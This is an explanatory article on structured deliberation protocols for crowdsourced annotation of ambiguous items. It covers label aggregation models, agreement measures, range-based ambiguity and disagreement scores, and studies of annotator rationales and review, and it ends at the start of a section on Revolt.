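# Structured deliberation protocols for crowdsourced annotation of ambiguous items

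## What a deliberation protocol adds to ordinary crowd labelling

Crowdsourced annotation means paying many people, called annotators, to label items, usually through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They might judge whether a comment is toxic or whether a sentence implies that someone lived in a certain city. Researchers and companies use the labels to train and test software that classifies text or images. Annotators ordinarily work separately, which works well enough for many tasks, but they often disagree about the same item. A deliberation protocol is a set of fixed rules under which they can give reasons for their labels, read each other's reasons and revise.

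### Combining labels from people who work alone

In ordinary crowd labelling, several annotators label each item without seeing one another's answers, and the requester (whoever commissioned the work) combines the labels into one, most simply by majority vote. If each annotator has a 70% chance of getting a yes/no item right and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three annotators is right 78% of the time, and a vote among eleven is right 92% of the time.

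Under majority vote a careless annotator counts as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered the standard remedy. Their problem was patient records, where observers made errors and nobody knew the true answer. They gave each observer *j* a table of error rates θ, which holds, for every true category, the probability of each label the observer might give. With those tables, and with the share π of items in each category, Bayes's rule yields the probability that an item with labels *y* belongs to category *k*:

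$$P(z=k \mid y) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an example in which the minority label is the more probable one. The two categories, here called "toxic" and "not toxic", make up 20% and 80% of comments. Two annotators label a comment toxic and a third labels it not toxic. The first two recognise 75% and 65% of toxic comments, but they also label 40% and 30% of non-toxic ones toxic. The third recognises 90% of toxic comments and 80% of non-toxic ones. Multiplying each category's share by the probabilities of the three annotators' labels gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for "toxic" and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for "not toxic". After rescaling these to sum to 1, the probability that the comment is toxic is only 11%.

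The requester doesn't know the error tables in advance, so they estimate them by expectation maximization (EM). The procedure starts from provisional answers, usually the vote shares. It scores each annotator against those answers, recomputes the answers with the new scores, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with three labels per item and annotators who miss positives more often than they raise false alarms. The Dawid–Skene model recovered 88.1% of the true labels, against 79.4% for majority vote. This simulation favours the model, because the model estimates separate error rates for each category.

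The multiplication in the formula is valid only if errors are independent given the true answer, meaning that one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. This is still the usual starting assumption, and *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) includes it in its problem statement. Suppose three annotators, each right 80% of the time on an evenly balanced question, give the same label. If their errors are independent, the label is correct with probability 98.5%. If the second and third always interpret items as the first does, even when the first is wrong, the probability is still 80%, and the formula overstates it by counting one piece of evidence three times.

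Annotators share some errors. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Annotators' values also produce patterns in their labels. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) object in *Dealing with Disagreements* that aggregation treats an annotator's judgments of different items as unrelated when they often reflect one outlook. As a result, two comments containing the same phrase can get opposite majority labels only because different people labelled them.

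When most annotators share a mistake, adding votes makes the majority label less accurate. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) used a task whose guidelines state that working in a place does not count as having lived there. If 60% of annotators infer from a sentence about a woman who works in Lagos that she lives there, one annotator is right with probability 40%, a majority of three with 35%, and a majority of eleven with 25%. Collecting a hundred more labels would not correct the error and would make the wrong answer look settled.

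Skill weighting can correct the label on such an item if the dissenters have done better elsewhere, as in the 11% example. It cannot if the same misreading runs through a large part of the data, because the annotators who share it agree with one another and EM treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Drapeau and colleagues cite an earlier system for linking names to database entries whose precision stayed below 85% however many workers its designers added. They attribute this partly to workers being isolated, since one who has solved the problem cannot convince the rest. Here a single sentence ("the guidelines exclude workplaces") could correct the misreading when adding more votes would not, and their system, MicroTalk, shows annotators a counterargument of this kind.

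Once annotators have read each other's reasons, their revised labels are no longer independent, so five matching revised labels should not be counted as five separate pieces of evidence. A requester who feeds them into the Dawid–Skene model as if they were independent will get probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

### Why annotators disagree

Whether sharing reasons helps depends on why annotators disagree. In *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), crowd workers rated the toxicity of online comments, including "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." One participant in the discussion found this comment only slightly toxic.

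An annotator might mislabel an item through a simple mistake, such as reading the rating scale backwards or noticing only the "lol" in a message. A second look usually fixes this, and reading another annotator's reason for their label can prompt one.

The comment is also ambiguous because annotators don't see the message it answers. It is teasing if addressed to a friend who keeps asking when the film starts, but contemptuous if addressed to a newcomer who politely asked for a source. Annotators can find both readings through discussion, but they still won't have the missing message. *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* found that annotators judged a higher proportion of samples toxic when they had context. Ambiguity in this sense is uncertainty within one annotator, which is different from disagreement between annotators. Five people can all be unsure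 and still give the same label, or all be certain and split three to two.

Two annotators may also agree on everything about a comment except the label. Both think the writer is talking down to someone, but one counts condescension as toxic and the other thinks toxicity starts at insults and threats, so they disagree even though neither has overlooked anything. Differences like this are common. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports some form of disagreement on 85% of comments and identifies raters' own experience of harassment as one influence on their ratings. Davani and colleagues cite an earlier finding that feminist and anti-racist activists differ systematically from crowd workers on what is hate speech.

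Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide the causes of disagreement a little differently, into operational failures, ambiguous policy wording and value pluralism. They recommend training and quality control for operational failures, clearer wording for ambiguity, and deliberation about how to accommodate different views where values diverge. They mean ambiguity in the rule, not the item. For example, a ban on "rude" comments leaves open whether sarcasm counts. They concede that this ambiguity overlaps with differences in values, since clarifying a rule often means picking a side. Chen and Zhang's workers picked a side when they proposed, as guidance for later annotators, that demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic. Their guidance makes the rule clearer by deciding against annotators who tolerate condescension.

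A three-to-two vote doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. The requester learns more from written reasons, though how much more is uncertain. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often could not accurately report how they had reached a decision, and a stated reason may be a justification made up afterwards.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Studies of deliberation report a few numbers, which a small example can define. Two annotators, Ana and Ben, label ten comments. In the reference answers, which are treated as correct, comments 1 to 4 are toxic. Ana marks 1, 2, 3 and 5 as toxic, and Ben marks 1, 2, 3 and 6.

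| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of labels that match the reference answer | Ana: 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| F1 | Balance between finding the toxic comments and not raising false alarms | Ana has 3 hits, 1 false alarm, 1 miss: 2×3 ÷ (2×3 + 1 + 1) = 0.75 |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of items on which two annotators give the same label | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | Chance: 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52; alpha: (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58 |
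| Label entropy | Spread of the labels on one item, in bits | Five annotators split 3 to 2: −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 |

The chance term for alpha is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool match. Here, 8 of the 20 labels are "toxic". The calculation follows Passonneau and Carpenter's version. Krippendorff's full formula adds a small-sample correction, which changes the result to 0.60. Cohen's kappa, another common coefficient, bases chance agreement on how often each annotator uses each label instead of on the pool. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and one bit when two labels split evenly.

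Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Ana and Ben both missed comment 4, which raises their agreement. Passonneau and Carpenter observe that two annotators who always give the wrong answer on a yes/no task agree perfectly. Conversely, accurate annotators can have a low alpha when most items belong to one class. If 95% of comments are harmless and two annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 82% of items but alpha is only about 0.25. A rise in alpha after a discussion therefore means that annotators came closer together, but not necessarily closer to the reference answer. Accuracy estimates from small samples are also uncertain. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 items has a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%.

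### Collecting opinions or applying a standard

Labels can be scored for accuracy only if there is a reference answer, and whether there is one depends on what the requester wants the labels for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two purposes in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive labelling, the requester collects what people think, as in a survey. In prescriptive labelling, the requester writes down one standard and asks annotators to apply it, as a social media company does with its content policy. Under a prescriptive scheme, disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Under a descriptive scheme, disagreement may be a real difference of opinion, which the requester wants to record, or it may be error, and the requester cannot tell which from the labels alone.

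To test the contrast, the researchers randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of alpha for larger groups, measures their agreement beyond chance. Annotators asked for their personal feeling agreed on 73.9% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.20. Those asked to apply criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, agreed on 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. A control group answered the same criteria question with only a short definition and agreed on 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.15, about as low as the first group.

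That experiment involved no discussion, and the jump from 0.15 to 0.78 came with detailed guidelines alone. This is a high bar for any deliberation protocol on a prescriptive task, and a requester who has not yet written proper guidelines should probably do that first. However, Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines can cover every entry, and annotators fall back on their own judgment in the cases left out. Discussion has the most to offer a prescriptive project in those cases.

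Discussion can undermine descriptive labelling, which aims to capture annotators' differing opinions. If an annotator who tolerates condescension gives way to one who does not, the requester loses one of those opinions. Discussion can still expose slips and misread items, but agreement cannot be the measure of success, and the requester may do better to keep several labels per item.

### The steps of a protocol

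Annotators used discussion to reconcile their labels before crowd platforms existed. *Development and Use of a Gold-Standard Data Set for Subjectivity Classifications* (Wiebe, Bruce and O'Hara, 1999) describes four judges who independently tagged 504 newspaper sentences as reporting facts or expressing opinions. The researchers then estimated the most probable answer for each sentence, using a statistical model with the same independence assumption as Dawid and Skene's. Each judge received a list of the sentences they had tagged differently from that answer, and could accept it or argue against it. Three of the judges also discussed the differences with each other. The feedback changed 22 of the 504 answers and led to a new coding manual, which all four judges used to tag 500 new sentences.

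Among the three judges who took part in the discussion, pairwise kappas rose from 0.60 to 0.76, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.57 to 0.65. The fourth judge missed the discussion for logistical reasons but received the same list of differences and the same new manual. That judge's kappas with the others hardly changed (0.62 to 0.64, 0.60 to 0.59, 0.58 to 0.59). Wiebe and colleagues conclude that the discussion was apparently important. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one judge who was not randomly assigned to miss the discussion, and it measures only agreement.

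The protocols that researchers later built for crowd workers share the same basic steps. Each annotator first labels the item alone, which preserves a label that nobody else has influenced. Some or all of the annotators then give a reason, in their own words or by marking a passage. They then see reasons from people who chose differently, and keep or change their own labels. An annotator who labelled the Google comment harmless might read that "You are an adult" treats the other person as a child, and then decide whether that matters.

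Designers differ over whether annotators should exchange arguments live. In a live exchange, an annotator can answer the exact point a partner raised, but the requester has to get people online at the same time and pay them to wait or respond quickly. For that reason, Drapeau and colleagues chose a delayed exchange, in which the system stores an argument and shows it to later annotators, who cannot ask what it meant.

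Protocols also vary in how much participants know about each other. In Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues' *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), workers chatted live under random pseudonyms. The researchers chose text over voice or video because earlier work suggested that tone of voice and feeling less anonymous bias how groups reach consensus. In the Delphi method, an older technique for expert panels, participants never interact directly and see only a facilitator's summary between rounds.

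The remaining choice is whether the group must agree. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on juries in which requiring unanimity brought more conflict, more changes of mind and more confidence in the verdict. Some of those changes may come from persuasion and others from conformity, where someone outnumbered gives in without having heard a better reason. The two can't be told apart from a unanimous result alone. Schaekermann and colleagues therefore asked each worker separately for a final label, offered "irresolvable" as a third answer, and kept the revised labels hidden until the group had finished.

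## Choosing which items to discuss

Workers in Chen and Zhang's study discussed about ten items in an hour, so a requester with thousands of items has to choose which to discuss. The items on which annotators' labels differ most are the obvious candidates, but some of them lack context, and Chen and Zhang cite Schaekermann and colleagues' finding that discussion can fail in such cases.

Judgment Sieve is Chen and Zhang's procedure for sorting items before discussion. The requester measures ambiguity and disagreement separately. Items that leave individual annotators unsure get more context, and items on which annotators are sure but disagree go to a discussion group.

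### Asking annotators for a range

A single rating doesn't show how sure the annotator was. Someone who rates a comment 4 out of 7 for toxicity may find it moderately toxic or may have no idea. *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) describes a rating tool that collects a range instead. Annotators see a slider with several already rated comments along it as anchors. They move a lower handle up from the bottom and stop at the first anchor they can't confidently call less toxic than the new comment. Then they move an upper handle down from the top in the same way. The range between the handles contains every rating they would accept.

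The anchors also reduce disagreement that comes from people using the scale differently. Chen and colleagues had ten annotators rate each item once on a scale marked either with words, such as "somewhat toxic", or with seven example items. The examples lowered the standard error by about 13% both for toxicity and for how filling a pictured meal would be. However, they raised it by about 60% when annotators guessed people's ages from portraits. Annotators already share an understanding of "40 years", and a photo of someone whose age is hard to guess is a poor substitute. The final version of the tool shows both words and examples. It makes sense to add such anchors before paying anyone to discuss items, since some disagreements may disappear.

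The scatter of single ratings appears to be a poor substitute for ranges when a requester wants to identify ambiguous items. Chen and colleagues found almost no relation between the width of annotators' ranges and the spread of single ratings that other workers gave the same items (R² below 0.01). Some of that may be noise, because each figure is based on only a handful of people. But they also asked workers to compare toxicity comments in pairs and say which was more toxic, or that they couldn't tell. When the researchers inferred ambiguity from the spread of ratings, they misclassified 43.5% of the pairs that workers could tell apart as indistinguishable. Using ranges also overestimated ambiguity, but misclassified only 22.1% of those pairs.

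Ranges take longer to collect than single ratings. The median annotator spent 592.5 seconds on training and ten toxicity comments when giving ranges, and 238 seconds when giving single ratings. The anchors should also be easy to place. If annotators can't tell where an anchor belongs, they can't give a very narrow range beside it, and clear items will look ambiguous.

### Scoring ambiguity and disagreement

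Suppose *N* annotators rate an item on a scale from 0 to 1, and annotator *i* accepts the range from *l<sub>i</sub>* to *u<sub>i</sub>*. Chen and Zhang define the item's ambiguity as the mean width of the ranges:

$$M_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i - l_i)$$

Disagreement starts from the share of annotator *i*'s range that annotator *j* also accepts:

$$O_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(\min(u_i,u_j)-\max(l_i,l_j),\,0\big)}{u_i-l_i}$$

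Wide ranges overlap more by luck, so Chen and Zhang subtract the overlap they would expect if *j*'s range lay at a random place on the scale. They take this to equal the width of *j*'s range, on the reasoning that a range covering 70% of the scale should on average cover 70% of anyone else's range. They add up the results over all the other annotators, average over *i* and reverse the sign:

$$M_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \big[\,O_{ij} - (u_j - l_j)\,\big]$$

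A positive score means that the ranges overlap less than chance would produce, and a negative score means that they overlap more.

Suppose three annotators rate the comment "Read the rules before you post." Two find it mild and choose [0.1, 0.3] and [0.2, 0.4], while the third finds it rude and chooses [0.7, 0.9]. Every range is 0.2 wide, so ambiguity is 0.20. The first two annotators each share half their range with the other, which gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Neither overlaps with the third, which gives 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for each of those pairs. Adding each annotator's two values gives 0.1 for each of the first two and −0.4 for the third. The mean of these totals is −0.07, and reversing its sign gives a disagreement of +0.07.

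A second invented comment, "Nice work, genius", could be a joke between friends or an insult. The three annotators choose the ranges [0.1, 0.8], [0.2, 0.9] and [0.15, 0.85], each 0.7 wide, so ambiguity is 0.70. The first two ranges overlap by 0.6, which is 0.857 of their width and gives 0.857 − 0.7 = 0.157. The third overlaps each of them by 0.65, which gives 0.929 − 0.7 = 0.229. The totals for the three annotators are 0.386, 0.386 and 0.457, and disagreement is −0.41. The requester would send the first comment to discussion and look for the context of the second.

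The score of −0.41 makes the second group look more united than it is. On a scale of length 1, two ranges 0.7 wide share at least 0.4, even at opposite ends. Chen and Zhang's rule for expected overlap ignores the ends of the scale. If the random ranges have to fit on the scale, the expected overlap for these three annotators is about 0.88 or 0.89 instead of 0.7, and the disagreement score becomes −0.04, close to chance. The same correction moves the first comment from +0.07 to +0.13. The order of the two comments doesn't change, but in a large batch the uncorrected formula will push items with wide ranges down the list for discussion.

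The formula also underrates disputes between very certain people. When no two ranges overlap, the score is *N* − 1 times the mean width. Three annotators with separate ranges 0.2 wide score +0.40, and three with separate ranges 0.05 wide score only +0.10, although they are surer of their positions. The formula also ignores distance, so ranges that narrowly miss each other score the same as ranges at opposite ends of the scale. A simple safeguard is to record the gap between the highest and lowest midpoints as well. That gap is 0.6 for the first comment and 0.1 for the second.

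Implementing the scores raises two smaller problems. Disagreement is a sum over the other annotators, so items with three ranges can't be compared with items with five unless the requester divides by *N* − 1. Also, an annotator who is completely certain can bring the handles together, which leaves a range of zero width and causes a division by zero. One fix is to count the overlap as 1 if the point lies inside the other annotator's range and 0 otherwise.

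### Testing guidelines written by discussion groups

Discussion protocols usually produce revised labels for the items discussed. Chen and Zhang instead wanted guidelines that later annotators could apply to similar items. Participants first rated an item alone, then saw one another's ranges and chatted live with one or two partners about why they differed. They could not leave the chat until someone had proposed a guideline. The researchers removed near-duplicates by hand and lightly reworded the rest, which left six guidelines for judging how similar two words are and five for judging toxicity.

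The test of the guidelines used 50 word pairs and 50 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. For each task, 25 workers rated the items without context or guidelines, as a baseline. Another 25 saw context, either the parent comment of a Wikipedia comment or an example sentence for each word in a pair. A further 25 saw the new guidelines but no context. Each worker rated ten items, so each item received five ranges per condition. Nobody who had discussed the items took part in these ratings, so the experiment measures the effect of reading guidelines that a discussion produced and can't show how taking part in a discussion changes a person's own label.

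Among the 10% of items with the most disagreement at baseline, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Among the most ambiguous 10%, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Across all 50 items in each task, however, the guidelines had no significant effect on disagreement or ambiguity, and the mean of each rose slightly. The guidelines also made the most disputed word pairs significantly more ambiguous. Chen and Zhang suspect that the guidelines gave annotators more kinds of similarity to consider and led them to notice readings they would otherwise have missed.

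The falls of 22.2% and 11.2% need some caution because they are based on only five items, a tenth of the 50. The researchers picked those five for their extreme baseline scores, and extreme scores tend to fall when measured again. An item may have scored high partly because its five raters happened to be an unusual mix. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and half of their variation between items is noise of this kind. The five highest of 50 would then average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean at first and about 0.85 when new people rated them, even with the same instructions. The percentages are also hard to interpret because zero on this scale means overlap at chance level, not perfect agreement.

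The context condition is a partial check on this. New workers rated the same five items without the guidelines, so a fall due to chance alone should have appeared there too. Chen and Zhang report a significant reduction in disagreement only between the baseline and the guidelines, which is some evidence that the guidelines helped. However, they don't report a significant difference between the guidelines and the context condition, which is the comparison that matters here. Context may also have raised disagreement, which could have hidden a chance fall. Across all items, mean disagreement was 2.06% higher with context for word pairs and 3.54% higher for comments, though neither rise was significant. The study had no second baseline group rating the same items with nothing added, which would have separated the effect of the guidelines from chance.

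The evidence that context reduces ambiguity is stronger. Context significantly lowered mean ambiguity across all 50 items in both tasks, and that comparison doesn't depend on selecting extreme scores.

Chen and Zhang also simulated the full sorting policy. They used the ratings made with context for the most ambiguous tenth of items, the ratings made with guidelines for any other item in the most disputed tenth, and the baseline ratings for the rest. Mean disagreement and mean ambiguity were below the baseline in both tasks. The largest falls were 8.7% in disagreement for word pairs and 6.4% in ambiguity for comments, but the overall reductions were not significant. The policy changed the ratings of at most a fifth of the items, so a large effect was unlikely. Chance also inflates these reductions, because the policy replaces the most extreme baseline scores with new ones. For now, the case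 for sorting items rests more on the reasoning behind it and on the results for context than on any measured gain from discussing selected items.

### Why the guidelines did not carry over

The groups wrote their guidelines while discussing items from the same sets that later annotators rated. If the guidelines had little effect on those sets, they would probably have no more effect on a new one.

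Chen and Zhang found many of the guidelines too narrow or too vague. For example, "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic" covers a comment that attacks a deletion policy, but it doesn't apply to most comments, and it doesn't resolve whether "only an idiot would write this policy" is toxic. For word pairs, one group proposed that "Words part of a natural progression are more similar," but annotators who disagree about whether "breakfast" and "dinner" are similar could also disagree about whether they form a natural progression. The guideline on condescending comments is also hard to apply, because annotators often can't recognise condescension without seeing the message that provoked it.

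The set-up probably contributed. Two or three people looked at one item at a time and had to write something before moving on. They were told that there was no single correct guideline and that any rule that settled their disagreement would do. That is a reasonable way to get people to finish, but it lets a few crowd workers decide what the labels will mean. A requester with a standard to apply should treat the proposed rules as drafts, choose between them, and test them on items that nobody has discussed.

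Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, a dissertation that includes the same study, suggests that expert-led discussion might produce guidelines that are less specific. Chen also points out that guidelines accumulate until annotators can't find the one they need, as happens to paid content moderators with many pages of instructions. The dissertation offers an alternative based on case law, in which the requester keeps the instructions short and annotators look up earlier decisions on similar items. A discussion group would then pass on the item it had settled, preferably with its reasons, without having to invent a general rule from one example.

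### A rule for selecting items

A requester can sort items with the widths of the ranges and the gaps between their midpoints:

| Ranges | Midpoints | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Close together | Keep the labels |
| Wide | Close together | Add missing information and collect new ranges |
| Narrow | Far apart | Discuss |
| Wide | Far apart | Add information first, then discuss if annotators still differ |

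The last row follows the order Chen and Zhang used in their simulation, though they allow exceptions. For example, moderators who face a new kind of post may have to talk first to work out which facts to look for.

The table doesn't define "wide" or "far". Chen and Zhang took the top tenth on each score, which limits how many items are discussed but selects five out of 50 even if nobody seriously disagrees about any of them. If the labels will be used to make a decision, a cutoff based on that decision can work better. Suppose a site removes comments that score above 0.6. The comment about reading the rules is then worth discussing, because one annotator's range is entirely above 0.6 and the other two are entirely below it. If annotators choose [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4] for another comment, they also differ, but the comment stays up either way.

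Chen and Zhang advise against searching for the best cutoff, since a requester would have to try every treatment on every item to find it. They recommend several rounds instead, so that an item can get its missing context in one round and become suitable for discussion in the next. They tested only one round, so they have not shown that more rounds help. In each round, the requester should also have new annotators rate a few of the selected items again, unchanged. The fall in disagreement on those items estimates how much of the improvement on the other items is due to chance.

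More context doesn't always make ranges narrower. The pair "bank, money" became more ambiguous when annotators saw the example sentence "He sat on the bank of the river." They had probably been thinking of the financial kind, and the sentence made them aware of another meaning. Chen and Zhang regard this as a real increase in uncertainty that a requester would want to know about. That seems right if the other meaning could be the intended one, but here the researchers had picked the word's sense at random, so context should come from where the item was actually used.

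The rule will miss some items that need attention. When all the annotators share a misreading, as in the Lagos example, their ranges can be narrow and close together, so the rule will keep the labels. Only reference answers on a sample of items can expose such an error. The rule can also flag items that don't need discussion. Someone who read the scale backwards will look like a confident dissenter, so it's worth asking annotators to check their own ratings before bringing a group together. Chen adds that sorting items gains little when discussion is unwanted, as in a survey of preferences, or when there is no context to add, as may be the case on a purely perceptual task.

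Many annotation tasks ask for a category, so annotators can't give a range. Chen and Zhang suggest soft labels, in which each annotator divides 100% between the categories. Ambiguity is then the spread within one annotator's percentages, and disagreement is the difference between annotators' percentages. They name several possible measures but test none of them. One convenient choice is to measure ambiguity as the average entropy of the annotators' percentages, and disagreement as the entropy of the pooled percentages minus that average (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). If three annotators give "toxic" 95%, 90% and 10%, ambiguity is 0.41 bits and disagreement is 0.53 bits. If they give it 50%, 55% and 60%, ambiguity is 0.99 bits and disagreement is almost zero.

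People are generally bad at estimating their own uncertainty, as Chen and Zhang note, so soft labels bring back a problem that the ranges were meant to avoid. It may be easier to ask annotators to tick every category they could accept. Chen and colleagues took the idea of ranges partly from earlier work that used this method. An item needs more information if individual annotators tick several categories, and is a candidate for discussion if each annotator ticks only one but they choose different ones.

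## Collecting a first label and a reason for it

Once an annotator has seen that three other people called a comment toxic, they can't give the label they would have given alone. The requester needs that independent label because it shows which items are in dispute, can be used in a Dawid–Skene model, and makes any later change of mind visible. The interface should therefore save it before showing anything from other annotators, and store any revised label separately.

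Workers should give their reason along with their first label, since people who write one after reading other reasons may just repeat what they have read. However, having to give a reason can itself change the label. In one experiment described below, workers who had to support their labels were right much more often than workers who didn't. Researchers who compare plain labelling with "write a reason, then discuss" will therefore credit the discussion with any effect of the writing. A fairer baseline is to have workers give a label and a reason without discussion.

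### What to ask for

Suppose an annotator labels the comment "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." as toxic. The requester could ask for any of these along with the label:

| Request | Possible answer | Work for the annotator | Use in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A highlighted passage | "You are an adult" | Little for a short item, more for a long one | Others can check it quickly, and software can compare passages |
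| Free text | "It treats the other person like a child" | Composing a sentence or two | Gives others an argument they can answer |
| A cited rule | "Rule 3: demeaning remarks are toxic" | Finding the rule, if there are guidelines | Shows whether people are applying different rules |
| Confidence | "70% sure", or a range of ratings | Seconds for a percentage, longer for a range | Helps to separate ambiguity from disagreement |
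| Expected source of disagreement | "It depends on the earlier message" | Choosing from a short list | Suggests whether to add context, clarify a rule or start a discussion |

The annotator can only answer the last request with a guess, because they haven't seen any other labels. The guess can still save money. If several people say that the earlier message is missing, the requester can look for it before paying anyone to discuss the comment.

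Passages copied from the item are easier to check than explanations in the worker's own words. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search query and to copy two or three sentences from the page as support. When the researchers gave no guidance on length, workers copied too little to explain their judgments. Asking for single keywords was also a poor choice, since it might encourage workers to call a page relevant just because it contained the search term.

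Annotators can quote an insult to show that a comment contains one, but no quotation can show that a comment has none. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) return to the same experiment in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* and report that, to show a page was not relevant, most workers quoted something that summed up its actual subject, and some just typed "N/A". The researchers considered not requiring a rationale for "not relevant" labels, but that would have tempted workers to choose those labels because they took less work. A later project that they describe gave assessors a list of ready-made reasons for such pages, with free text as a fallback. A similar list could work for harmless comments.

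Free text lets annotators mention the guidelines or facts from outside the item, which they can't do with a passage alone, but it also lets them write almost anything. Kutlu and colleagues cite earlier work in which compulsory comments produced a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to filter out with software. Drapeau and colleagues narrow the request by asking workers to argue in terms of the guidelines. I expect a passage plus one sentence to be enough for most discussions, but this is a guess about cost, not a measured result.

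Whoever writes the reference answers should give reasons too. In a pilot study by McDonnell and colleagues, the crowd and one of the researchers largely agreed with each other but not with the reference answers. Those answers came without reasons, so the researchers could not work out the cause of the disagreement, and they switched to another data set.

### Whether giving a reason improves the label

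The main experiment used 700 web pages, with reference answers from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running evaluation of search systems. The researchers collected five labels per page under each of three designs. In the first, workers gave only a label, on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the second, they also copied a passage. In the third, the review design, one worker gave a label and a passage, then four reviewers saw both, confirmed or changed the label, and explained in their own words why they agreed or disagreed. Anyone on Mechanical Turk could take part, and every task paid five cents.

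These are the accuracies after reducing the scale to "relevant" and "not relevant":

| Design | Smallest number of workers | Five workers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 65% (one worker) | 86% |
| Label and passage | 80% (one worker) | 92% |
| Label and passage, then review | 85% (one worker and one reviewer) | 96% |

The researchers ignored the content of the passages when they calculated the 80% and 92% accuracy figures. Workers may have read more carefully because they had to find a passage, or because they thought someone might check it. Different people may also have done the two tasks. Kutlu and colleagues point out that both tasks paid the same, so workers who expected finding a passage to take longer may have avoided that task or given up. If those workers were the less careful ones, accuracy would rise even if nobody read more carefully.

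They could partly check this on the 43% of the data that remained after a later data loss. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks did about three quarters of the work in both designs. Both these workers and the less experienced ones were more accurate when they had to give passages (78.5% against 63% and 74.7% against 61.5%, respectively). A difference in experience therefore doesn't explain the gain, though a difference in diligence still could.

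Practised workers averaged 29 seconds per task when they had to give a passage and 27 when they didn't. But only 8% of workers, about 33 per design, reached 20 tasks. Newcomers took longer on both tasks, and their times fell more slowly when they had to find passages. In an earlier study of film reviews, annotators took about twice as long when they highlighted several phrases per review as when they gave only a label. For a small batch of items, collecting reasons may therefore take more than two extra seconds per item.

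The agreement figures need more caution because they don't fit the accuracies. McDonnell and colleagues report that Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.79 when workers gave passages. But if five workers are right 80% of the time on average, and their majority is right on 92% of pages, pairs of workers can agree on at most 82% of labels, which limits kappa to 0.64. The researchers combined labels on the four-point scale, where ties can raise the limit, but only to about 0.76. At least one of the figures must be wrong or rest on a different calculation.

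The gain in accuracy also does not appear everywhere. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) found in *Revolt* that asking workers for written justifications, with no further step, did not make them label images more accurately. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that passages make workers more accountable than free text does because passages are easier to check. The type of item may also matter. A worker can label a long web page after reading only its title, but having to find a passage makes them read further. An image takes only a glance, whether or not the worker has to justify the label. If this explanation is right, requiring a reason would do little to improve accuracy on one-line comments.

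McDonnell and colleagues also tried using the passages to choose between labels. They kept only the labels whose passages closely matched another worker's passage, and accuracy with five workers rose from 92% to 96%. However, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) found in *Crowd vs. Expert* that the filter lowered accuracy on a larger collection, with roughly 25,000 labels. The filter is also a poor fit for deliberation because it removes labels with unusual passages. If only one annotator notices an exception at the bottom of the page, that annotator's passage will be unusual, but it is the one the others most need to see.

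### What a second worker's review adds

In the review design, the first worker's label was right on 78% of pages. Review corrected 82% of the wrong labels and made none of the right ones wrong, raising accuracy to 96%. McDonnell and colleagues credit this to "the second-stage reviewer", but 96% is also their figure for four reviewers combined. With one reviewer they report 85%, about the same as for five workers who gave only labels. The 85% may be too low, because Kutlu and colleagues explain that ties between the worker and the reviewer counted as "not relevant", even when the reviewer was right. Based on the published figures, accuracy with a single reviewer is somewhere between 85% and 96%.

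Some corrections show how a reason helps the next person. For a search about adopting dogs, a worker labelled a page "definitely not relevant" but quoted its text about rescue dogs that needed a home. The reviewer noticed the mismatch and changed the label. On another page, the reviewer lowered "definitely relevant" to "probably relevant" because the rescue organisation was in Australia and the searcher was probably American. This reviewer had found a gap in the task, because the search description didn't give a location.

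The experiment didn't include reviewers who saw the first label without the passage, so it can't show how much the passage contributed. The reviewers also had to write an explanation, which may have made them more careful. All four saw the same label and passage, which partly explains their high agreement with each other (a kappa of 0.85).

### Revolt: explaining only the disputed items

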